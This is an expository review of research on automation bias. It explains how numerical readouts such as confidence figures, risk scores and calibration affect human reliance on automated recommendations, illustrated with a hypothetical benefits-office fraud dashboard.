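# Automation bias: how numerical summaries and dashboards shape human judgement about automated decisions

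## Automation bias and the numbers on the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available evidence, including when the output is wrong. Psychologists who studied cockpits brought the term into use in the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. The same concern now applies to software in hospitals, courts, recruitment and welfare offices. In many of these places a person still makes the final decision, usually working from a screen. Much of what the screen shows is numerical, including the system's confidence, its past accuracy, a person's level of risk and the expected gain from an action. A readout is any number or numerical graphic that a system shows to the person deciding.

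Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the system's output. Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias concerns over-reliance, and some definitions say so directly. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Under-reliance is common too, and professionals often discount the scores a system gives them. The strength of automation bias also varies with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence.

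### Omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. A writer using a spell-checker can make both errors, by overlooking a misspelling that the program failed to underline or by accepting a "correction" that puts the wrong word in the sentence.

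Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999, which is the starting point for most later work. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students had only the instruments, while the other half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response.

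The aid failed on twelve of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert although the instruments showed that something needed a response, and on the other six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The researchers had told the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable and that the other instruments were always accurate. Students who checked those instruments could therefore have got every event right.

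Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not flag, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Because students without the aid caught almost all of these events, the comparison rules out plain inattention. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. There is no equivalent figure for the other group, which received no directives.

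In the same experiment, the aid improved overall performance, which is why offices and airlines buy such systems. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. People can therefore show automation bias and still perform better overall. Whether the gains outweigh the errors depends on how often the system fails and how much harm its failures do. In a cockpit or a courtroom, six serious errors may well do more harm than eleven minor gains can offset.

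Pilots have made the same kind of error as students at a simple simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

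*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two possible explanations for a commission error of this kind. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In strong automation bias, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The difference matters for screen design, because moving the contrary evidence next to the recommendation may help a person who never looked at it but is much less help to a person who looked and discounted it. The students' button presses and the pilots' engine shutdowns do not show which kind of bias occurred.

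### Measuring reliance

The flight simulator figures are easy to interpret because the gauges were always right. Reliance is harder to measure in most decisions because there is no gauge that is always right.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces, half of them real and half synthetic, were real. Each face appeared with a prediction, "real" or "synthetic". Some participants read that the predictions came from AI, and others read that they came from humans. The researchers had made up all the predictions and set exactly half to be right, but did not tell participants this.

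Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. The 43% agreement with wrong predictions overstates how much participants relied on them, because the faces were difficult and people in an earlier study classified about a third of them wrongly without guidance. On that baseline, about 13 of the 17 agreements would have happened anyway, so the wrong predictions changed about four answers in 40. The correct predictions improved about as many. Overall accuracy was therefore almost the same with guidance (66%) as in the baseline without it (67%).

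Participants who believed the predictions came from AI followed 48.4 of the 80, and those who believed they came from humans followed 46.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. On average, the study found that participants readily took advice but showed no special deference to machines. However, among participants with "AI" guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. No such pattern appeared among those with "human" guidance. Bengio and colleagues cite a related randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions if they thought well of AI, or if a correction took extra effort.

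The agreement fraction measures how often a person agrees with the system, but it doesn't distinguish someone who took the system's advice from someone who had already reached the same view. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe two measures that make this distinction. For both, the person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the system's. The weight of advice is used for numerical estimates and measures how far the person moved towards the system's recommendation. Someone who first guesses 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the way, which gives a weight of 0.5.

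Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this two-step procedure, though with little agreement on which figure to report. That choice greatly affects the result. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, wrong advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, while they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help. When several AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, the rate of being misled rose above 10%. The 1.7% isn't directly comparable with the 43% from the faces, because it covers only correct answers that teams abandoned, while the 43% covers all agreement with wrong advice.

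The two-step procedure requires people to write down a verdict before they open the system's recommendation. Few officials work this way, so the experiments measure a more deliberate process than most offices use. Ibrahim and colleagues add that none of these measures suits a long conversation with a chatbot, where there may be no single recommendation to accept or refuse.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a deeper objection to how "error" is used, arguing in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should judge a decision by what the person could have known and what was at stake, not by how it turned out. Their example is a person deciding from a weather forecast whether to carry an umbrella. If the day stays dry, taking the umbrella was not necessarily a mistake.

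The reasoning rests on expected value, which is the sum of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and a person loses 10 points for getting soaked and 1 point for carrying an umbrella, whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, so taking it is the better decision, even though it will look unnecessary on seven days out of ten. With a 5% chance of rain, the expected loss from leaving it falls to half a point, and leaving it is better. A person who knows neither the chance of rain nor the penalty for getting wet cannot make this comparison, and an experimenter has no grounds for calling that person's choice biased.

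Many conclusions in the literature are too strong by this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI assistance. Researchers in 39 of them concluded that people decided badly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 studies had given participants enough information to identify the best decision.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the usual definitions of reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers in such experiments mostly trace the losses to people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should have followed it less. For example, if a system is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of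 the time, and the person can't tell the system's good advice from its bad, the person does best by always following the system. They will still be wrong in one case out of ten, and the conventional count records every one of those errors as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues propose to define reliance only over the cases where the person and the system disagree:

reliance = Pr(final decision = system's recommendation | system's recommendation ≠ person's own judgement)

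They compare this rate with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the lost payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To reduce these losses, a person with mistaken beliefs about the system's accuracy may need to see its record, while someone who knows the record but does not examine the individual case may need a reason or a nudge to do so.

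This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the flight simulator experiment, since the students knew that the gauges were infallible and the aid was not. It applies more to the faces study, where participants did not know that the predictions were no better than a coin toss and received £5 however well they did. A participant who deferred to a wrong prediction on a hard face may have been acting sensibly. Over-reliance and under-reliance are therefore best read as descriptions of what happened, and judging whether someone was at fault requires knowing what they could see.

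### Four kinds of readout

The 1999 monitoring aid showed its users messages but no figures, and the researchers described its reliability in words. Current systems commonly attach numbers to their output. Four kinds of number need to be distinguished because they mean different things.

A confidence figure is a system's stated probability that a particular recommendation is correct, such as the 80% when a screening program marks an X-ray "fracture, 80%". Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 recommendations it marks 80% are correct. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident. A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated,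 but the forecasts would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A performance score, such as accuracy, describes the system over many cases. If a program has read 94% of X-rays correctly, the one now on the screen may still be much easier or harder than the average X-ray in that record.

A risk score is a number or band that predicts how likely a person is to have a bad outcome, such as missing a court date or returning to hospital within a month. It is easy to confuse with a confidence figure because both can appear as percentages. A 30% risk of readmission is the patient's estimated chance of returning, not a measure of how sure the system is about that estimate. Like confidence figures, risk scores can be calibrated, so that about 30 of every 100 patients with a 30% score are readmitted.

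An action's expected gain is its possible benefits minus its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a food inspection costs £150 and has a 20% chance of uncovering a problem worth £2,000 to prevent. Its expected gain is 0.2 × £2,000 − £150 = £250. This is an average over many inspections. No single inspection yields £250, since about four in five lose £150 and one in five gains £1,850. The average is only as accurate as the estimates of the 20% chance and the £2,000 benefit.

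### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. An automated system flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. In human review, an official looks at each flag on a dashboard and can accept, change or reject the system's recommendation before it takes effect. The dashboard may show any of four readouts beside the flag: a confidence figure, a performance score, a risk score for the claimant or the expected gain from stopping the payment. The official does not know which of the flagged claims are honest. If the official upholds a flag on an honest claim, the claimant loses money that the office owes them, and if the official clears a fraudulent claim, the office keeps paying it.

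## Why a number outweighs a description

A benefits official may see a claimant's fraud risk as a number, 87%, and everything else in words, such as a colleague's note that the claimant is "usually reliable" and "going through a difficult few months". The official has to weigh the number against the note, and people tend to give an attribute more weight when it appears as a number, even when a description would have told them the same thing.

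### Quantification fixation

Quantification fixation is the tendency to favour the option that is better on the attribute shown as a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Does counting change what counts?* and tested it in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered every experiment, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. In the basic design, participants choose between two options, each better on one attribute. The options are the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assign which attribute each participant sees as a number.

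In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Milton, at $100 a night with three stars, and Hotel Luxe, at $400 with five. Half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of shaded stars. The other half saw the ratings as 3.0 and 5.0 and the prices as rows of shaded cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices on the website ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for about $100. When the ratings were numerical, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numerical.

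The gap between $100 and $400 may look bigger than the gap between one cash symbol and four, which could account for some of the shift. Other experiments avoided this problem. In one, participants picked a conference venue using a key that translated each score into words, so that 5 meant "excellent" and 3 meant "moderate". They chose the better-connected but less sustainable venue 78.0% of the time when connectedness was shown as a number, and 60.8% of the time when sustainability was. In another, participants chose an intern based on grades shown either as letters or as percentage ranges, both familiar formats, and the choices shifted by about 15 percentage points.

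These comparisons show that format changes choices, but they don't show what people would choose if every attribute had the same format. The promotion experiment supplied that baseline. Its 2,000 participants decided which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the firm, while the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. The verbal versions used phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and again included a key.

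| Chance of advancing | Chance of staying | Chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Words | 32.7% |
| Number | Number | 27.9% |
| Number | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Number | 21.8% |

The difference between the all-verbal and all-numerical groups was small enough to be due to chance, so using numbers did little by itself to change the decision. The distortion came from mixing formats, and an obvious remedy is to use one format for all attributes.

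The effect also cost people money. In a hiring game, participants chose one of two real workers and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They saw each worker's scores on a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a bar. The maths score better predicted trivia performance. Participants chose the worker who was better at maths 66.5% of the time when the maths score was shown as a number, and 54.5% of the time when the angles score was. Those who saw the angles score as a number earned about 6% less. A field test on Facebook and Instagram, where people voted on which charity should receive $1,000, found a shift of similar size, but it had only 236 participants and the result could be due to chance.

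### Ease of comparison

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to judge the difference between two values. On their account, differences that are easier to grasp influence the choice more. Most people can subtract 70 from 90 at a glance, but working out how far "likely" falls short of "highly likely" takes an extra step, even with a key.

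If that is right, awkward numbers should have less influence. The researchers tested this by asking 2,000 people to vote between two proposals for a park, one with high benefit to the community but low efficiency, and the other the reverse. Each participant saw one attribute as numerical scores and the other as a bar graph. The scores were either easy to read, 75/100 and 25/100, or the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92. With easy scores, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was numerical, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, a slight reversal of the effect.

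The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* report a repeat with different scores, in which making the numbers hard to use reduced the shift from about 34 percentage points to about 25. Both experiments support comparison fluency as a cause, but most of the effect remained in the second, so something else probably contributes.

One possible explanation is that people take a number as a hint that an attribute matters more, because somebody took the trouble to measure it. To test this, the researchers showed 500 people the template for a choice between restaurants, with the values left blank, and asked whether cost or travelling time mattered more. Of those who expected cost to be given as a number, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% of those who expected travelling time as a number. The difference is small and in the opposite direction from what we would expect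 if people took numbers as hints. The test could rule out a shift of more than about 10 points, whereas the format had moved actual choices between such restaurants by 26 points. However, the test relied on what people said about importance, and they may not have known what was influencing them.

Misjudging the descriptions does not explain the effect either. In another experiment, 78% of the participants asked to compare a difference shown in numbers with the same difference shown on bar graphs correctly judged the two equal. Making that comparison before choosing did not reliably weaken the effect.

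People who feel comfortable with numbers are more susceptible to this effect. In a sample of 602 American adults, matched to the national population, participants chose which of two charities would receive a dollar. The charity with the better financial score received 56.0% of choices when that score was shown as a number and 25.9% when the other score was shown as a number instead, a gap of 30 percentage points. Chang and colleagues then measured subjective numeracy, which is how capable and comfortable people feel with numbers, on a six-point scale. Each additional point on the scale was associated with a gap about 10 percentage points wider. Scores on a short test of numerical ability made no reliable difference. This pattern fits the explanation that numbers have more influence when they feel easy to use, and it suggests that recruiting officials who are good at maths would not be enough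 to protect against the effect.

### From hotels to flagged claims

These experiments are relevant to dashboards because an official who compares an 87% risk with a written account of someone's circumstances is also weighing a number against a description. However, they do not measure automation bias, because participants had no machine recommendation to accept or reject. The scores came from hotel listings, committees, auditors or earlier games.

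The official considers one claim at a time, unlike most participants, who compared two options. In one experiment in the supplement, however, participants saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. When Hotel Luxe's rating was numerical, 72.4% chose to book it, compared with 40.2% when its price was numerical. The effect can therefore arise without a second option on the screen, though the format made little difference for the other hotel, Hotel Milton.

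The more important difference is that a number and a description on a real dashboard rarely carry the same information. The researchers made them equivalent, so any shift in choices came from the format. A real fraud score may summarise thousands of past cases while a colleague's note records a hasty impression, and the official then has good reason to put more weight on the score. In other cases, the note may deserve more weight. An official who follows the 87% is therefore not necessarily showing quantification fixation, and we can't tell from the experiments how strongly it affects someone with years of practice and time to read a file. Still, as in the experiments, the weight an official gives to the score will depend partly on its numerical format.

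### Anchoring

Automated systems often go beyond describing one attribute and give a numerical answer to the question a person is trying to answer. This number can act as an anchor, a starting value that draws later estimates towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974 and showed that even an irrelevant number can produce it.

Researchers usually measure anchoring with the weight of advice, which they also use to measure reliance. Its formula is:

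weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The system's figure is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 35%. The weight of advice is (35 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.75. If the pathologist had reacted against the system and dropped to 10%, the weight would have been −0.5.

Giving advice a high weight is not in itself an error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. In earlier research, people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, while general practitioners who received an AI estimate of cancer risk moved about 54%.

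*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with a prediction from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

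The system improved the experts' estimates overall, reducing their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no countdown. The researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because a common DNA sequencing method needs at least that share of tumour cells and can miss a mutation below it. In 29 of the 560 assisted assessments, correct advice coincided with a change from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. In 38, or about 7%, the system was wrong and an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong too. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still do net harm at the threshold used to make a decision.

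The average weight of advice was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues calculated it with a variant of the formula that uses only the size of each change, so every result falls between 0 and 1. The pathologist who dropped from 20% to 10% after seeing 40% would score 0.25 on this variant instead of −0.5, despite moving away from the advice. Some of the 0.51 is probably ordinary inconsistency, because the two sets of estimates were made two weeks apart and experts who look at the same image twice often give different answers anyway. No group made a second set of estimates without the system for comparison. In a separate statistical model, the system's prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, but this model has a related weakness because the expert and the system were both looking at the same cells.

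The countdown made the experts rely on the system more, raising their average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.54. Harmful reversals were equally common, with 19 in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to establish the size of that difference. The difference in weight of advice is more reliable because any inconsistency between the two rounds should affect both figures, although rushing may itself make people less consistent.

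Experts who had more experience, or had felt more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the system less. Those who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more. An official's confidence in a decision is therefore poor evidence of independent judgement if it was formed with the system's answer on the screen. The experts also saw which cells the system had detected and examples meant to explain its reasoning, so the experiment cannot isolate how much the number alone influenced them.

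### The same risk as a percentage or a frequency

Two numbers with the same meaning can also lead to different decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who judge whether patients with mental disorders are likely to harm someone after leaving hospital. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association and received 409 replies.

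Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003), in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, report how clinicians responded to two statements of the same risk. Among clinicians who read that "20 out of every 100 patients" similar to a Mr Jones were likely to commit an act of violence, 41% would refuse to discharge him. Among those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% would refuse. Ease of comparison does not explain much of this difference, because 20 out of 100 is as easy to use as 20%.

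The researchers attribute the difference to the images each format brings to mind. In follow-up studies, a percentage led people to imagine one person who would probably harm nobody, while a frequency led them to imagine the violent patients among the hundred. One participant given a frequency described "some guy going crazy and killing someone". A simpler experiment gave a similar result. People could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl, and many preferred a bowl with seven red beans in 100 to one with a single red bean in ten. They knew their odds were worse but said they felt they had a better chance with more red beans to draw.

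Format also affected clinicians' own estimates. They judged the same patients less likely to be violent when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. Only 28% of the association replied, so the 41% and 21% may not represent the profession. The gap between them is more informative, but it does not show which group decided better. A decision about whether to keep a patient with a 20% risk of violence in hospital should not depend on whether the hospital's software shows the risk as a percentage.

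### Numbers without an explanation

People can be impressed by numbers they do not understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they accounted for their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, and another described its actions without giving reasons. The third displayed only its Q-values, its estimates of the future reward it could expect from each available action. Participants did not know that the figures were Q-values, or which figure belonged to which action.

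Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but rated it more intelligent. One wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many thought they could later use the numbers to diagnose faults or predict behaviour, although a Q-value does not explain why one action is better than another. Participants without a background in AI also trusted the numbers, but they did so because they could not understand them and took this as a sign that the robot was clever.

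Ehsan and Riedl's finding seems to conflict with the park experiment, in which awkward numbers lost influence, but the two studies measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured how much a number swayed a choice between options, and a number that is hard to compare is of little use in making that choice. Ehsan and Riedl report people's opinions of a machine, which an incomprehensible number can improve without helping anyone decide. Their participants watched videos and had no decision to make, so the study is evidence of misplaced trust, not over-reliance. With a dashboard, misplaced trust could lead to over-reliance if an official who cannot interpret a figure concludes that the system must be competent and accepts its recommendation.

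### When a story outweighs a number

Older research seems to point the other way, holding that statistics are dull and hard to process, while stories and images move people. There is good evidence for this. The story of one victim draws more sympathy than figures about thousands, and *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* cites research in which warnings worked better as vivid scenarios than as frequencies of harm. The paper also describes how people feel the difference between no deaths and one death far more strongly than the difference between 500 deaths and 600.

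Yet the paper also gives cases in which a percentage dominates. In one study, participants wanted to give the chance of winning a gamble and the size of the prize roughly equal weight, and thought they had, but their ratings gave the chance 5 to 16 times as much weight. In another, people who read that equipment for an airliner's crash landing could save 98% of 150 people in danger supported buying it more strongly than those who read that it could save 150 people. A percentage has a fixed minimum and maximum, so anyone can see that 98% is high, while few people know whether 150 lives is a lot for a piece of safety equipment.

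A number's influence depends on what it competes with. In the experiments on quantification fixation, the competing attribute was shown as a bar, a row of symbols, a letter grade or a stock phrase such as "highly likely". None of these stirs emotion, and the number was easier to use. When an outcome carries strong emotion, people can become almost indifferent to its probability. A lottery jackpot feels much the same at odds of one in 10,000 as at one in 10 million, and people may still fear a toxic chemical after learning that the exposure is tiny. Numbers thus have the advantage when people compare options on dry, brief information, but lose it to stories that bring a particular person or a frightening event to mind.

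In a benefits office case file, an 87% risk score easily outweighs a short description such as "difficult few months". A letter in which the claimant describes feeding two children from a food bank may have more influence than the score, whether or not the score is accurate. A dashboard that reduces the letter to "difficult few months" therefore gives the score more weight before the official has read anything. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may even turn against numbers in moral decisions, where quantifying something can feel distasteful, but they did not test this, and all their evidence comes from choices about things like hotels, parks and promotions.

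## Confidence figures attached to single recommendations

A benefits office's dashboard might attach 90% confidence to one flag and 60% to the next. An official who expects to judge eight claims in ten correctly then has reason to accept the first recommendation and rely on their own reading of the file for the second. This comparison works only if the dashboard's figures and the official's estimate of their own ability are both accurate.

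### Where the figure comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "fraudulent" and "honest". It computes a probability for each category, recommends the most probable one and usually displays that probability as its confidence. A random forest, a common type of classifier, runs each case through many decision trees and averages their results. If the average for "fraudulent" is 0.8, the screen shows 80%. This calculation does not guarantee that the program will be right about 80% of the new cases that receive that figure.

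Many classifiers are overconfident. Training often pushes the predicted probability of the correct category towards 100%, even on examples the program already classifies correctly, so its confidence can exceed its accuracy on new cases. Calibration can also worsen over time. A fraud model built on last year's claims may still show 90% confidence after the benefit rules change and its accuracy falls.

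A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

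A user can also ask a language model how sure it is and get a reply such as "fairly sure" or "80%". The model generates that reply the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may not match the probabilities behind the answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read from the token probabilities.

Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort recommendations into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more recommendations:

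expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of recommendations in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

If half the recommendations show 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and the other half show 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points.

### The cost of a wrong figure

Suppose an official working alone judges about 80% of flagged claims correctly. The official cannot tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones, so they follow either their own judgement or the system's recommendations, whichever seems more accurate.

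| System shows | System is right | Official's choice | Official's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | Follow the system | Falls from 80% to 70% |
| 90% | 90% | Follow the system | Rises from 80% to 90% |
| 70% | 90% | Decide alone | Stays at 80% |

An overconfident system lowers this official's accuracy by ten points, and a calibrated one raises it by ten. With an underconfident system, the official is no worse off but misses a possible gain of ten points. The official cannot check the 90% figure, so by the standard Hullman and colleagues proposed, the lost accuracy should be attributed to the display and not to bias in the official.

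Confidence figures are more useful when they vary. Suppose the system shows 90% confidence on half the claims and 60% on the rest, and both figures are calibrated. Its overall accuracy is 75%, below the official's 80%. Yet an official who follows it on the first half and decides alone on the second will be right on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85% of claims.

This gain depends on the official being equally accurate on both halves. Suppose the claims that are difficult for the system are also difficult for the official, who gets 90% of the first half right and 70% of the second. The same policy then gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%, which is no better than the official working alone, even though the confidence figures are perfectly calibrated.

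### Miscalibrated figures in experiments

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group of 42 people, but the researchers set its average confidence at 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

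Participants first practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers, then said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. In a second experiment, 126 new participants read a statement about the AI's calibration before they practised. They learned the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. For the overconfident AI, the statement gave the example of a system that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time.

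| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration, not told | Accuracy gain, not told | Recognised the miscalibration, told | Accuracy gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.6% | 6.5 points | 76.2% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points | – | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26.2% | 7.2 points | 73.8% | 8.0 points |

Every group improved with the AI's help, but participants shown calibrated figures improved most, by 11.9 points. People working alone judged 65.1% of these photographs correctly, so this gain implies an accuracy of about 77%, better than the AI's own 70%. Miscalibration of only ten points removed around two-fifths of that gain. Participants accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when it was overconfident and rejected more of its correct ones when it was underconfident.

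Most participants who were not told about the miscalibration thought the AI's confidence figures were about right. They could judge the AI only by whether it agreed with them. An official who never learns how past claims turned out is in much the same position.

Telling people that the AI's confidence figures were inaccurate helped them recognise the problem but hardly improved their own accuracy. Participants with the overconfident AI adopted its advice 46.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% in the first experiment, but they rejected good advice along with the bad. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although its answers were just as accurate as before. They would have done better to subtract ten points from each figure and otherwise treat the advice as before. Because the second experiment combined the warning with feedback, the results do not show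 how a warning would work by itself.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. The 184 participants each solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering alone, they saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The researchers used labels because people disagree about whether a figure such as 75% is high or medium.

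The simulated AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, it showed low confidence in a correct answer or high confidence in a wrong one. On the remaining five, it showed medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with appropriate labels and by 2 points on the seven with misleading labels.

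Fregosi and colleagues call these calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but calibration normally describes many recommendations together. A calibrated system that shows 90% is still wrong one time in ten, and this experiment would have counted each of those errors as miscalibration. The 20 and 2 points therefore compare cases in which the label was a good guide to the suggestion with cases in which it misled the same people, not a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Across the whole set, the high and low labels were almost uninformative, because they fit eight suggestions and misrepresented seven, but they still strongly influenced participants.

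Low-confidence labels were especially harmful when the AI's advice was correct. When participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one, the ratio of rejections to acceptances was about 0.5 with a high-confidence label and about 6 with a low-confidence one. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% of such puzzles right, so most participants had much to gain from the AI. However, each puzzle always had the same label and place in the order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves.

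Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. Suggestions with suitable labels averaged 2.21, only slightly more than the 2.09 for those with misleading labels. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a system's confidence is accurate.

Whether people do better with numbers or with simpler symbols may depend on the case. In Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, 104 people chose replies to customers' emails from a list that an AI had ranked. Some saw decimal confidence scores and others saw traffic lights. The AI ranked the correct reply second for two of the ten emails:

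| Score of wrong first reply | Score of correct second reply | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | Yellow, then red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |

The decimals may have made a narrow lead look decisive in the first case, while the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the correct reply in the second. Two emails are too few to show which format is better. Markus and colleagues also cite research in which a confidence percentage had little effect on how much people relied on the system when they could see its overall accuracy.

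### People's confidence in themselves

An official needs a reasonable idea of their own chance of being right before they can compare it with a system's confidence figure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that the system's confidence can change how confident people are in their own answers. They asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and reported their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants' own answers were right about 64% of the time.

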